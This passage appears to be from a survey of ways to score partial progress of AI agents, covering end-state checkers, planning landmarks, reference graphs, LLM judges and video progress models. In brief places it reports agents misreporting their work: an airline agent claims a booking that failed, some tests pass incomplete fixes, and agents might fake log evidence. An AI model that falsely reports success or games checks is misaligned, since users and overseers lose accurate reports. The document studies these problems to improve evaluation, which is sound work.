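The correct first move doesn't raise the score. Putting B on C at once raises it to 0.5 but makes things worse, because A is now under two blocks. The agent then needs four moves: taking B and C off, putting B back on C, and putting A on B. The last three rows all have a score of 0.5, but the agent needs four more moves from one of those states and only one from another.

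This happens because the two conditions interact, and achieving one too early blocks the other. *WebArena-Pro* handles some interactions by letting a check depend on an earlier one, so the later check fails whenever the earlier one does. Making "A on B" depend on "B on C" would remove the undeserved credit in the fourth row. It would not help with the third row, where B is on C and the problem is what is underneath them.

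Household goals can have the same problem. Suppose the goal is for the milk to be in the fridge and the fridge to be closed. If the fridge starts closed and the score counts every condition that holds, a robot has 0.5 before it moves. Opening the door lowers the score to 0, putting the milk in raises it to 0.5, and closing the door raises it to 1. A robot that puts the milk in but leaves the door open gets the same score as one that does nothing. The 2025 challenge doesn't seem to have given much credit this way, since four teams had a *Q* of 0.0000 on the public tests, but the formula alone doesn't prevent it.

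Someone who defends goal conditions can reply that *Q* was never meant to measure distance. If the user interrupts the robot, they can see from *Q* how many of the things they asked for are now true. This is a good defence when the parts of a task are valuable separately. A robot that has filled three of four gift baskets has done something useful, however long the fourth would take. The defence is weaker for a block tower, or for a hotel booking where the agent has cancelled the old room and not yet reserved the new one. Pass or fail is less misleading in those cases because it doesn't score the middle of the task.

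### Wrong verdicts, and how to fix them

Both kinds of end-state score depend on software to recognise a finished task, and this software makes mistakes. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, measured how often it does so on 165 tasks, using websites modelled on real ones, including an online shop, a forum and a map. They ran GPT 5.5 on every task in four set-ups, each with a limit of either 15 or 25 actions. All four gave the model a written memory of what it had done so far, and two also gave it guidance on how to do the task.

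The benchmark's checker graded all 660 attempts, and people then reviewed the ones it had failed. They relied on the state of the website where they could, then on screenshots, the log of actions and the final answer. The model's own notes came last and could never override the other evidence. The reviewers changed a failure to a success only if the evidence showed that the agent had done what the user asked.

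| Set-up | Passes according to the checker | Passes after review | Wrong failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 actions, no guidance | 49 | 58 | 9 |
| 15 actions, guidance | 49 | 61 | 12 |
| 25 actions, no guidance | 43 | 57 | 14 |
| 25 actions, guidance | 51 | 63 | 12 |

In total, the reviewers overturned 47 of 468 failures, or 10%. The checker had missed between 15.5% and 24.6% of the successes in each set-up, as counted after the reviewers' corrections. Common causes were correct answers in an unexpected format, changes to a website that its rule did not detect, and good results followed by a final action that it could not accept.

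This is a serious error rate, but Gan and colleagues did not review the attempts that the checker had passed, so their corrections could only raise the success rates. The true rates may be lower than the corrected ones if the checker also passed some bad attempts, as the *OSWorld 2.0* checker could when it accepted a driving route in place of a walking one. The corrections barely changed the order of the four set-ups. The one tie became a narrow lead, and no set-up overtook another. This is mildly reassuring, although the audit covers only one model, with one attempt per task in each set-up.

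Gan and colleagues also measured progress during the attempts. They split each task into subgoals that a reviewer could verify, and after each step they calculated the share that were met at that point. Unlike *AgentBoard*'s progress rate, this share can fall, for example when an agent fills in a form correctly and then overwrites it. They also record the highest share reached, so a developer can see both how far the agent got and how much it later lost. In 40 failed attempts that had used up all 25 actions, the highest share averaged 56.2%, and eight attempts reached at least 80%.

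People who favour end-state grading can accept all of these findings. To correct the 47 verdicts, the reviewers had to ask only whether the agent had done what the user wanted. They did not need to decide which steps count as progress or how much each one is worth. Once someone finds an error of this kind, a programmer can often fix the checker so that it accepts, say, a travel time written in several formats. Anthropic describes a larger repair on CORE-Bench, where Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%. A researcher found that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that nobody could reproduce the results of some tasks exactly. After fixes and a switch to less restrictive agent software, the score was 95%. (The new software may account for some of that gain.)

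Anthropic also suggests an easy way to find broken tasks. If a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the fault is usually in the task or the grader. This check finds graders that reject everything, but it misses wrong passes. To find those, an evaluator has to read successful attempts too, which takes time, and people may still disagree about what the user wanted. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict.

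Two experts will probably agree more easily on whether a task is finished than on how much of it is done. In one WebArena-Lite task, the agent had to produce a sales report for February. It found the right page and entered the right dates, but stopped without running the report. Reviewers might disagree about whether that is half the job or nine tenths of it, but they would agree that the user has no report.

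## The case for crediting every valid route

A third group of researchers would keep partial credit but correct the subgoals used to award it. Ma and colleagues rewrote a ScienceWorld task to rule out the blast furnace. This group would instead leave the task unchanged and give credit for using either the furnace or the stove.

### Facts that no route can avoid

The best theory for this comes from automated planning, the study of how software can find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. In this field, a landmark is a fact that becomes true at some point in every valid plan for a task. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2010) illustrates this with a parcel delivery. A truck has to take a box to the only airport in its city, and a plane then carries the box to another city. "The box is at the airport" is a landmark, and if there is only one plane, so is "the box is in the plane".

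With a second plane, neither "the box is in plane 1" nor "the box is in plane 2" is a landmark, because a valid plan can use either plane. Together, the two facts form a disjunctive landmark, a set of facts of which every valid plan must make at least one true. In the ScienceWorld task, "the stove is on" is not a landmark by itself, but it forms a disjunctive landmark with "the blast furnace is on", provided nothing else in the lab gets hot enough.

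Landmarks also have orderings. Some are strict, as when the box must reach the airport before it can be in a plane. Others are only "reasonable", which means an agent can break them but will have to undo something later. For instance, a driver could go to the airport before collecting the box but would then have to drive back for it.

In *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019) divided the number of landmarks achieved by the number found. They used this score to guess which goal an agent was pursuing from its actions so far. The formula is still *m/K*, but every item on the list is something no successful agent could have skipped.

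### Counting the landmarks that remain

LAMA, a planner that won its category at an international competition in 2008, estimates how far a state is from the goal by counting the landmarks still to be reached. It counts two kinds:

- **Landmarks it has not yet accepted.** LAMA accepts a landmark when the fact is true and it has already accepted every landmark ordered before it.
- **Accepted landmarks that are required again.** These are facts that have become false and that either belong to the goal or must hold immediately before some landmark that LAMA has not accepted.

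This handles the Sussman anomaly, where counting goal conditions failed badly. Block C starts on block A, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. The landmarks are the two goal conditions and three others, that A, B and C each have nothing on them and so are free to move or build on. B and C have nothing on them at the start.

| Moves made so far | Share of goal conditions | Landmarks remaining | Fewest moves left |
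|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C to the table | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B onto C | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| C to the table, A onto B | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| C to the table, B onto C | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The correct first move now counts as progress because it frees A. Putting B on C first makes the count worse. LAMA does not accept this step because it breaks the reasonable ordering "free A first". LAMA also counts "nothing is on C" as required again, because C still has to move. *AgentBoard*'s running maximum can't fall when an agent does damage.

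The last two columns match perfectly in this tiny puzzle, but on larger problems the count is a rough estimate. Richter and Westphal say it can't compete with established estimates on its own, so LAMA combines it with another one. The count can even be above zero when the goal has been reached, if the plan broke a reasonable ordering on the way. LAMA therefore checks for the goal separately, and a benchmark that counted landmarks would have to do the same.

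Landmarks also make poor targets. An earlier method had a planner reach them one at a time. Its plans were often longer than necessary, because work on one part of the task undid work on another, and it sometimes hit a dead end on a task that had a solution. For example, an adventurer with little oil may need a burning lamp in a cellar. Lighting the lamp at the front door achieves a landmark, but the oil may run out on the way down. An agent can therefore have a good landmark score in a state from which it can no longer finish the task. LAMA avoids this problem by searching for the original goal and using the landmark count only as a guide.

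### What fairness to every route costs

A fact must appear in every valid plan to be a landmark, so finding a new route can remove landmarks but never add them. If the only known way of doing a task passes through five intermediate facts, all five count. If someone then finds a second way that shares three of them, and a third that shares only one of those three, one intermediate landmark remains. When a task allows enough different routes, only the goal itself is left, and the landmark score becomes pass or fail. That score is valid but coarse, because an agent that is nearly done by an unusual method may score no higher than one that has just started.

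Disjunctive landmarks restore some of the detail. But a developer learns less from "the stove or the furnace is on" than from "the stove is on", and very little from a disjunction with twenty members. The number of possible disjunctions also grows exponentially, so LAMA considers only sets of up to four facts of the same type.

Finding landmarks is also hard, since confirming that a fact is a landmark requires ruling out every plan that avoids it. This decision problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. All known methods for such problems can take exponential time in the worst case.

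Planners get around this with shortcuts. One deletes every action that could make the fact true, assumes the remaining actions never undo anything, and checks whether the goal is still reachable. If it isn't, the fact is a landmark. This test misses some landmarks, but the ones it finds are real. The test needs a formal description of what every action does. The programmer of a simulated kitchen can write one, but nobody has one for the live web.

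### Branches written by hand

Without a formal description, people can list the alternatives they know about. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) does this for RealMobile, a set of 100 tasks on real phones running 14 commercial apps. Each task usually has three to six equally weighted subgoals. In one task, the agent has to like, favourite and tip a creator's latest video on the site Bilibili, where users tip with virtual coins. For the last subgoal, the agent must tip the video if the account has coins, but if it has none, the agent gets full credit when the page shows that the tip did not go through.

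RealMobile also has veto conditions, such as buying coins without permission or acting on the wrong video, that set the whole score to 0. This is a sensible way to handle cases like the agent that washes an egg, throws it away and still scores 0.75. Other rules check the order of steps where it matters. In a travel task, for example, the agent must find out which station a train leaves from before it looks up the taxi time there.

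Hand-written branches work well when the alternatives are few and depend on something visible, such as an account balance. They are much harder to write for another RealMobile task, whose goal is a two-day family trip from Beijing to Tianjin. Branches also don't help when the list of subgoals omits part of the task. One task is to find three songs in an online playlist and add them to the user's favourites in a music app. Its published subgoals are to find the playlist, open the music app, search for three songs, and make sure those songs match the playlist. An agent that searched for the right songs but never saved them would apparently score 1.

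### Merging successful attempts

Another way to find the routes is to look at what successful agents did. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) did this in *AGENTLENS* for coding agents that fix bugs in real software. They started with 2,614 attempts by eight models at 60 tasks and kept the 47 tasks with at least five successes.

Their method, AgentLens, labels each action as exploring, implementing, verifying or bookkeeping. It then merges five successful attempts into one graph. Attempts share a node where they do equivalent things, such as running two different search commands for the same text, and the graph branches where they differ. AgentLens never includes an attempt in the graph used to score it. The quality score runs from 0 to 100, and about two thirds of it depends on how closely the attempt resembles the graph. Most of the rest depends on whether the agent worked in an orderly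 way, without going backwards or blindly repeating itself.

Sahoo and colleagues focused mainly on "lucky passes", attempts that pass the tests through poor work. They classified 122 of the 1,136 successes (10.7%) this way. The rate was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

| Type of lucky pass | Number |
|---|---|
| Repeated trial and error | 42 |
| Incomplete fix that the tests did not catch | 41 |
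| Very short, with no checking | 19 |
| Different from the reference, but valid | 15 |
| Long, aimless exploration | 5 |

Some of these findings are useful to anyone who relies on end-state checks. For example, on one task, two agents passed even though the descriptions of their attempts mention no edit to the source code, which suggests a fault in the tests or the logs.

But 15 of the passes labelled lucky weren't lucky. In one, the agent reproduced the bug, fixed it, and checked the fix, but scored 37 because its work overlapped with only 11.3% of the reference. Without these 15, the lucky rate falls to 9.4%. More attempts may be mislabelled, because software assigned all the types, and its check for incomplete fixes relied partly on comparison with the reference.

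Five attempts are also too few to cover the ways agents work. About 53% of the successes were orderly but resembled the graph only weakly. AgentLens mostly avoided giving them low scores because it also credits orderly work, so the branching reference was not enough by itself. An agent also scores higher when its own habits are in the reference. When Sahoo and colleagues built the graphs without any attempts from the model being scored, seven of the eight models lost up to 3.8 points.

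Merging more attempts would cover more routes, but it would also include more bad habits. In 30 of the 47 tasks, at least one of the successes available for merging was a lucky pass. Merging may also be less accurate than comparing each attempt with every known success separately and taking the best match, which was slightly better at telling passes from failures (0.805 against 0.766, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The graph's advantage is that it shows a developer where an attempt left the known routes.

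### Planning the milestones in advance

A reference based on successful runs can't be built until some agent succeeds. *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model read the task and the list of available tools, then write about six plans that take different approaches, before any agent starts. Software discards malformed plans, such as those that name a tool that doesn't exist. It then keeps each milestone that appears in a majority of the remaining plans, which means at least four out of six.

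The majority rule is a compromise between detail and fairness. If the software kept only milestones that appear in all six plans, the list would be coarser and closer to a list of landmarks. Under the majority rule, up to two of the six imagined plans can succeed without a given milestone, and an agent that follows one of them loses credit.

Shi and colleagues compared their generated graphs with expert-written ones for ToolSandbox, a benchmark in which agents use tools for messages, contacts and calendars. The experts' graphs contained 84.0% of the tool operations in the generated graphs, and the generated graphs contained 81.9% of those in the experts' graphs. The agreement is decent, but both sets of graphs could be missing the same unusual routes. A more direct test would be to collect successful attempts that used unusual methods and count how often they lose credit.

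DynSTEER also uses the milestones to decide when to stop an agent. One rule stops the agent after 16 observations in a row without a new milestone. When Shi and colleagues replayed recorded ToolSandbox attempts, all the stopping rules together would have saved 17.7% of the steps, and this one 4.5%. But the rule could also stop an agent that is making good progress on a route nobody imagined, because an agent that reaches no listed milestones looks the same as one that is stuck.

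### Filling in skipped subgoals

DynSTEER gives no credit for a milestone until the agent has met the ones it depends on. Under the opposite rule, back-filling, an agent that meets a later subgoal also gets credit for any earlier ones it seems to have skipped. Making an ordinary list of subgoals more tolerant this way takes little work, since nobody has to write branches or collect successful runs.

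Back-filling, which credits earlier subgoals once a later one is reached, is clearly right when the later subgoal is impossible without the earlier one. If an agent has washed an egg in the sink, it must have picked the egg up, so a missing credit for picking it up is a detection error. Back-filling is also defensible when an agent boils a liquid with a blast furnace instead of the stove. Once the liquid is boiling, an agent that never touched the stove is as far along as one that did. The score is fair, though a developer who read the individual subgoals would wrongly think the agent had used the stove.

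Back-filling is misleading when the later subgoal doesn't depend on the earlier one. If an agent puts a dirty egg in the microwave, back-filling would credit it with washing the egg, raising its score from 0.75 to 1 on a task it failed. In the block puzzle, an agent that puts B on C too early would get credit for freeing A, even though it has just buried A under a second block. Likewise, if an agent guesses by searching for three popular songs about rain without opening the playlist, back-filling would credit it with finding the playlist.

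A benchmark should back-fill, meaning credit an earlier subgoal because a later one was reached, only when the ordering between them is strict. An agent can break a reasonable ordering, so reaching the later subgoal doesn't prove that it reached the earlier one. The benchmark also shouldn't back-fill from a fact that was already true at the start. Otherwise, factory robots that moved nothing would get credit for picking up every part that was already in its slot.

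### Letting a bot finish the job

Some benchmarks avoid listing routes altogether and test whether an agent's subgoals work. Malek, Choukrani and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-BabyBench*, ask language models to break a mission in the BabyAI grid world into subgoals. Many different lists are valid, so they don't compare the answer with a model list. They give it to a fixed program, OmniBot, which can see the whole grid and can solve every mission in the benchmark, and they score the list in three ways:

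- **Precision rate** is how often the bot completes the mission using only the listed subgoals.
- **Comprehension rate** is how often it succeeds when it may add subgoals of its own, such as opening a door that is in the way. The bot isn't told the mission, so it can't supply a goal that the list leaves out.
- **Assistance score** is the share of the bot's work that the list saves. If the bot would need eight subgoals by itself and has to add two to the model's list, the score is (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. If the mission fails, it is 0.

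Across seven models, comprehension ranged from 76% to 89% and precision from 36% to 72%. On missions that needed ten or more subgoals, precision was zero for every model, but comprehension was still between 53% and 72%. The models mostly identified the mission correctly but left out things like doors. Comparing their answers with a single correct list would not have separated these omissions from harmless differences in approach.

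An evaluator could score half-finished attempts the same way, by starting the bot from wherever the agent stopped and counting how many subgoals the bot still needed. This would give credit for any route without anyone having to list the routes. But the bot's particular way of finishing tasks would become a hidden reference. OmniBot, for example, adds a "drop" subgoal to missions that involve picking something up, and a model has to predict that subgoal to score well on precision. The method also needs a bot that can finish any task from any state, which exists for a grid world but not for a real kitchen or website.

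### Following the path or arriving

In navigation, crediting a reference route means scoring how closely the agent follows a recorded path, while crediting any valid route means scoring whether it ends up in the right place. If the recorded path goes round the left side of a pond and the agent goes round the right, it can do badly on path-following even though it gets a perfect score for arrival. An agent that follows the path but stops just short of the destination can fail on arrival despite a high path-following score.

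The fair score depends on the instruction. *EmbodiedWorld-200K* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of over 200,000 short journeys through 3D video games, each with the movements the player made. Some of the instructions describe the movement, such as advancing along a narrow dirt path towards a line of trees. Others name only the destination, such as "Head to the line of trees." An agent that took another route would not have followed the first instruction, because the path is part of the request. For the second, a path-following score would penalise a good detour or shortcut.

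Feng and colleagues use the destination-only instruction whenever the target is clear enough to identify, and the detailed one otherwise. The dataset therefore mixes requests that should be scored differently, so evaluators should report results for each kind separately.

LLM-BabyBench also has a navigation task, in which a plan passes if it reaches the target by any path. A separate efficiency score compares the plan's length with that of the bot's path. In rare cases a model finds a shorter path than the bot's, and its efficiency exceeds 1. A score for following the bot's path would have penalized that model.

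### Routes no one has taken

The main difficulty for this approach is that an agent may find a better route than the reference. A graph made from known successes can't contain a method that no agent has used, and a graph made from imagined plans can't contain one that the planning model didn't think of. Landmarks are the exception, because they follow from the rules of the environment and so cover every route those rules allow. But they are available only where someone has written the rules down, and they may provide very little information about a task with many solutions.

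The problem is worse for failed attempts. When an agent succeeds by a new method, the tests show that the method works, so someone can read the attempt and add it to the reference. All scores then have to be recalculated to keep old and new results comparable. But if an agent gets most of the way by a new method and then fails, nothing distinguishes it from an agent that was lost. AgentLens labelled 45.1% of failures "off-track", and some of those agents may have been close to an original solution.

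Partial credit is also most useful on the hardest tasks, which have the fewest successes to merge. Sahoo and colleagues had to leave out 13 of their 60 tasks because the eight models together produced fewer than five successes on each.

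## The case for letting a judge or a trained model estimate progress

Someone who watches an agent boil a liquid in a blast furnace can see that the task is nearly done without a list of subgoals, because they know what the task is for and can tell that the furnace will work in place of a stove. The fourth group of researchers wants to automate this understanding. Since there are too many routes to a goal to list, they would have a model read the record of an attempt, or watch a video of it, and estimate how far the agent got.

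A judge or trained model that estimated progress well could give fair credit even to a failed attempt that used a new method. It would also work where nobody can inspect the final state of the environment, since it would need only a record of the attempt.

### One question per subgoal

In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to agents that serve customers or manage someone's messages and reminders. They write each subgoal as a grading note, a plain sentence such as "Agent should enable Wifi." For each note, they give the judge, GPT-4.1, the task, the note and the full record of the attempt, and it answers "complete" or "incomplete". They repeat each query several times and take the majority answer. The progress score is the share of notes marked complete.

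The score is still *m/K*, but a model replaces *AgentBoard*'s text patterns in identifying completed subgoals. The model can recognise a subgoal however the agent words it, and it works for both airline bookings and phone settings without new checking software for each.

The majority vote protects against random mistakes. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three answers is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if the judge misreads a note the same way every time, voting doesn't help. In one airline task, most attempts got identical verdicts on every repeat, which shows the judge was consistent, though not that it was right.

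Agents also vary from one attempt to the next, so Chong and colleagues run each task *k* times and report

MaxProgressRate@*k* = the average, over all tasks, of max(*p₁*, *p₂*, …, *pₖ*)

where *pᵢ* is the progress score of attempt *i*. If three attempts at a task score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4, the task counts as 0.6. This measures what an agent can do at its best, but it hides how often it does it. On the easy airline tasks, with a simulated user who gave clear instructions, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.95 and Mistral Large 0.65. Over twenty attempts, both had a MaxProgressRate of 1.00.

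Taking the maximum over *k* attempts also makes the judge's false credits more likely to count. Suppose an agent never meets a certain subgoal, but the judge wrongly credits the agent with it in 5% of attempts. If those errors are independent, the chance of at least one false credit in twenty attempts is 64%. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and it gets worse as *k* grows.

Chong and colleagues compared the judge with human raters in eight small samples of 27 to 42 subgoals each. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.60 to 0.94. The two lowest values, 0.60 and 0.71, came from agents built on GPT-4.1, the same model as the judge. This might mean the judge favours output from its own model, but the samples are too small to tell.

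A bigger problem is that raters could mark a verdict "ambiguous", and Chong and colleagues counted every such verdict as agreement with the judge. A progress score is most likely to be wrong on ambiguous subgoals, and this rule counts the judge as right on all of them.

The judge also still holds an agent to a fixed list of subgoals. Chong and colleagues made the grading notes by converting the reference answers of existing benchmarks, and some notes specify a tool call. The instructions require the judge to mark a subgoal incomplete if no relevant tool appears in the record, even if the agent's answer is correct. An agent that gets the same result some other way can therefore lose credit. Used this way, a judge makes a fixed list easier to apply but doesn't make it cover more ways of completing the task.

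### When the plan differs from the reference

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, measured how judges treat routes that differ from the reference solution. The judges grade plans, not completed attempts. Each judge sees the reference solution but is told that it is only one of the correct solutions. A plan that differs from it counts as a logic error only if the plan has a real defect, such as relying on a result the agent hasn't obtained yet.

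Sun and colleagues compared human grades for 720 of these plans with the verdicts of several judges. They also looked separately at 54 plans that people had found correct but different from the reference, and at 213 correct plans that followed it.

| Judge | Agreement on 54 valid alternatives | Agreement on 213 plans that followed the reference | Agreement on all 720 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 98.1% | 92.2% |
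| GPT-5 | 96.3% | 90.1% | 88.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.4% | 95.8% | 78.6% |

Gemini 3 Pro was the best judge overall. It accepted 50 of the 54 alternatives. It wrongly rejected four of them, and it also rejected four of the 213 plans that followed the reference, so its error rate was about four times as high on unexpected routes. This is still probably far better than a fixed list would do. (The three judges differ by only one or two plans on the 54 alternatives, so the column says little about which of them is best at this.)

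All 54 of those plans were correct, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored 100%. Scores for accepting new routes therefore mean little without figures on how often the judge accepts bad plans. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro on the alternatives, but people had rejected 23% of all the plans Claude accepted, compared with 10% for Gemini.

Sun and colleagues also ran Gemini 3 Pro without the reference solutions. Its agreement with people fell from 92.2% to 80.8%, and about a fifth of the plans it accepted were wrong. This weakens the argument that nobody needs to write down a route. The judge could recognise most other routes, but it was much more reliable when given one that worked. Supplying one route still takes much less work than listing them all, and newer models may depend on it less.

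None of this evidence directly tests partial credit. Sun and colleagues have the judge grade each plan from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. On the 54 alternatives, Gemini 3 Pro's grades differed from the human grades by only 0.03 on average, but those plans were all correct, so most of them should have received full marks. A harder test would use plans that take an unusual route and fail halfway, because people most want a judge for such cases.

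### Credit for sounding finished

Judges tend to be lenient. Gemini 3 Pro accepted more plans than people did for ten of the twelve models that Sun and colleagues tested. The gap was largest for the weakest model, InternVL3.5-30B-A3B. People marked 31.7% of its plans correct, while Gemini marked 40.0% correct.

The danger is greater with completed attempts, because an agent can claim success it didn't achieve. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, give an example from an airline's customer service desk. The booking tool returned an error because the payment amounts didn't add up, but the agent told the customer it had booked the flight. A judge with generic instructions passed the attempt.

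Quinn and colleagues tried to reduce this over-crediting with a method called RubricForge, which improves the judge's written instructions, or rubric, and leaves the judge itself unchanged. It works as follows:

1. The judge starts with a generic rubric and marks a batch of attempts whose true outcomes are known from a check of the database.
2. A model looks at the attempts that the judge got wrong, along with their true outcomes, and rewrites the rubric to describe the signs that the judge missed.
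3. The software tests the new rubric on separate attempts and keeps it if it does at least as well as the best one so far.
4. After many rounds, the best rubric is fixed, and the judge uses it on new attempts without access to the database.

Rewriting used 85 attempts, choosing among rubrics used 26, and the final test used 62. Ten of those 62 attempts had succeeded and 52 had failed. The false-pass rate is the share of failed attempts that the judge passed.

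| Judge's instructions | Failures passed, of 52 | False-pass rate | Successes recognised, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic rubric | 9 | 17.3% | 2 |
| Generic rubric and four marked examples | 17 | 32.7% | 3 |
| RubricForge | 6 | 11.5% | 2 |

The drop from nine to six is a reduction of a third, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half. It amounts to only three attempts, and the difference in overall agreement with the database check is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.248). On WebShop, a simulated online shop, RubricForge passed 22 of 47 failed attempts and the generic rubric passed 23. The method may help a little, but the evidence is weak.

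The last column is more worrying than the false passes. With the RubricForge rubric, only two of the eight attempts that the judge passed had succeeded. A judge that marked every attempt as a failure would have been more accurate overall. Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now outdated model, served as both the agent and the judge, so these rates are very weak evidence of how a leading model would perform in the same role.

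Quinn and colleagues argue that a false pass is worse than a false fail, because a false pass can put a broken agent into use, while a false fail leads only to a retry. That priority is sensible for a company deciding whether to deploy an agent. It's less convincing here, because a strict judge may fail successful attempts that use the unusual methods judges are supposed to recognise.

WebShop is closer to a test of partial credit, because it gives each purchase a reward between 0 and 1 for how well it matches the request. RubricForge's scores ranked the attempts slightly better than the generic rubric's did (a rank correlation of 0.41 with the true reward, against 0.37), but they were further from the true values, with an average error of 0.34 against 0.29. With errors that large, a reader can't assume that an attempt the judge scores at 0.75 earned about three quarters of the reward.

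A better judge would fix only part of this, because the record can be misleading. In *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, people rated the progress of 96 attempts from their logs, without being told the outcomes. They gave the successful attempts an average of 8.86 out of 10 and the failed ones 7.88. Chong and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own method, where the judge cannot detect a database update that fails without leaving any sign in the record.

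### Making the judge point to evidence

One remedy is to base every subgoal on the task's text and every verdict on evidence in the log. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* presents GCPC, a method for doing this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes a checklist for each task from the instructions and the benchmark's official tests. It isn't given any attempts or a reference solution, because a reference could bias the checklist towards one route.

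Each item must quote the task's instructions word for word and, where possible, link to an official test that covers the same requirement. Software rejects any item that misquotes the instructions or links to a nonexistent test. The method produced 713 items across 87 tasks, and 82% of them linked to an existing test.

A second model, GPT-5.4-mini, then reads the log of an attempt and marks each item "yes", "no" or "abstain". Tool outputs and file contents count as evidence, but the agent's claims do not. The score is

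number of "yes" items / (number of "yes" items + number of "no" items)

The official test result can be added afterwards as an extra checklist item. If the log appears to satisfy all nine original items but the official tests fail, the score drops from 9/9 to 9/10. A failed attempt then can't get a perfect score, though 0.9 still seems generous.

The method passes some basic checks. Four attempts in which the agent did no real work all scored 0, whereas the idle robot arm in the factory tasks would have kept its credit. The researchers also took items that the judge had marked "yes" and replaced the decisive evidence in the log with a plausible but wrong value. The judge changed 73.5% of these answers to "no" and a few more to "abstain", but still accepted about one item in five. Its answers therefore often, but not always, depended on the evidence.

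GCPC also seems to separate good attempts from bad ones better than a judge that gives a single overall score. One measure is how often each method scores a successful attempt above a failed one, counting ties as half, so chance is 0.5. GCPC reached 0.689 and the overall judge 0.619. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.002 to 0.118, which just includes zero. When people compared two attempts at the same task, GCPC's scores matched their preference 73% of the time, against 61% for the overall judge.

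Scores still depend heavily on which model is the judge. When GPT-5.4-mini scored the same attempts three times, its scores agreed closely (0.905, where 1 is perfect agreement). The rank correlation between its scores and those of Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 0.615. Running the same judge repeatedly, as Chong and colleagues do, would not reveal this disagreement.

Letting the judge abstain is more honest than making it guess, but it makes the score less informative. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software, the judge abstained on 42.1% of items. The researchers paired a successful attempt with a failed one on each task, and the two scores were equal in 58 of the 74 pairs with usable scores. In one pair, both attempts seemed to meet all three requirements in the bug report, and only the official tests showed that one fix didn't work.

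Abstentions can also inflate a score, because the formula excludes them. An attempt with three "yes" items and five abstentions scores 1, the same as an attempt with eight "yes" items. GCPC therefore reports the share of items that the judge could decide. A reader needs both numbers, because an agent that leaves less evidence could otherwise look better. An agent trained on the score could also learn to fake the evidence.

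Quoting the task in a checklist prevents the common error of adding requirements that the task doesn't state. If the instructions say only "vaporize the liquid", no quotation from them can support an item that requires a stove. But quoting ambiguous instructions doesn't settle which reading is correct.

### Telling progress from a video

Researchers train models to estimate a robot's progress from camera images, because a robot in a kitchen produces no text for a judge to read. These models need examples in which every frame has a progress label. The easiest source is a recording of a person doing the task by controlling the robot. If the recording has *T* frames, frame *t* gets the label *t/T*, so the label rises steadily from 0 to 1 and nobody has to label the frames by hand.

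These frame-position labels measure elapsed time, so the same state can get very different labels. In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) report that the label for a flattened T-shirt ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 in their recordings. Suppose one person flattens the shirt in 10 seconds and folds it in 40. The flat shirt appears a fifth of the way through, so its label is 0.2. If someone else starts with a badly crumpled shirt, spends 160 seconds flattening it and folds it in 40, an identical flat shirt gets 0.8. The flat shirt can even get two different labels in a single recording, if the person folds a sleeve, dislikes the result and smooths the shirt out again.

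Training on these labels gives a model conflicting targets for the same input. At best, it can learn their average or rely on irrelevant clues to how long the recording has been running.

SARM replaces them with labels based on stages:

1. The researchers write down the stages of the task in order. They made two lists for the T-shirt, one short and one more detailed.
2. Annotators watch each recording and mark the frames where every stage starts and ends.
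3. Software calculates what share of each recording a stage takes up, then averages that share over all the recordings.
4. The averages set the progress value at the end of each stage, which is now the same in every recording.
5. Within a stage, the labels rise evenly from the starting value to the final one.

In symbols, a frame in stage *k* gets the label

*y* = *Pₖ₋₁* + *aₖ* × *τ*

Here *aₖ* is the average share of stage *k*, *Pₖ₋₁* is the sum of the average shares of the earlier stages, and *τ* is how far through the stage the frame is, from 0 to 1. In the T-shirt example, flattening takes 0.2 of one recording and 0.8 of the other, so its average share is 0.5. The flat shirt is now labeled 0.5 in both, and a frame halfway through the folding is labeled 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

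The trained model also works in two steps. One part predicts which stage the robot is in from recent images and the robot's joint positions. Another part estimates how far through that stage the robot is, and the formula combines the two outputs.

Chen and colleagues tested the model on 36 real attempts by robots, with 12 successes, 12 partial successes and 12 failures. The table shows how many of each group the models classified correctly. ReWiND is an earlier model that uses frame-position labels, and VLC's training encourages its progress estimates to keep rising.

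| Model | Successes, of 12 | Partial successes, of 12 | Failures, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARM | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| ReWiND | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| VLC | 12 | 0 | 0 |

VLC judged every successful attempt correctly but got every other attempt wrong. One might expect this form of over-crediting from a video model that has learned that progress increases over time. SARM made only one mistake, though 36 attempts is a small sample.

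Chen and colleagues then used SARM to decide which parts of the recordings a robot should imitate, giving more weight to actions followed by a rise in estimated progress. The resulting robot folded shirts that started flat in 83% of attempts and shirts that started crumpled in 67%, compared with 8% and 0% for a robot that imitated all the recordings equally. This is strong evidence that the estimates are useful for choosing training data, but it doesn't show that a shirt at 0.5 is half folded, since the number only reflects how long people typically took to reach that point.

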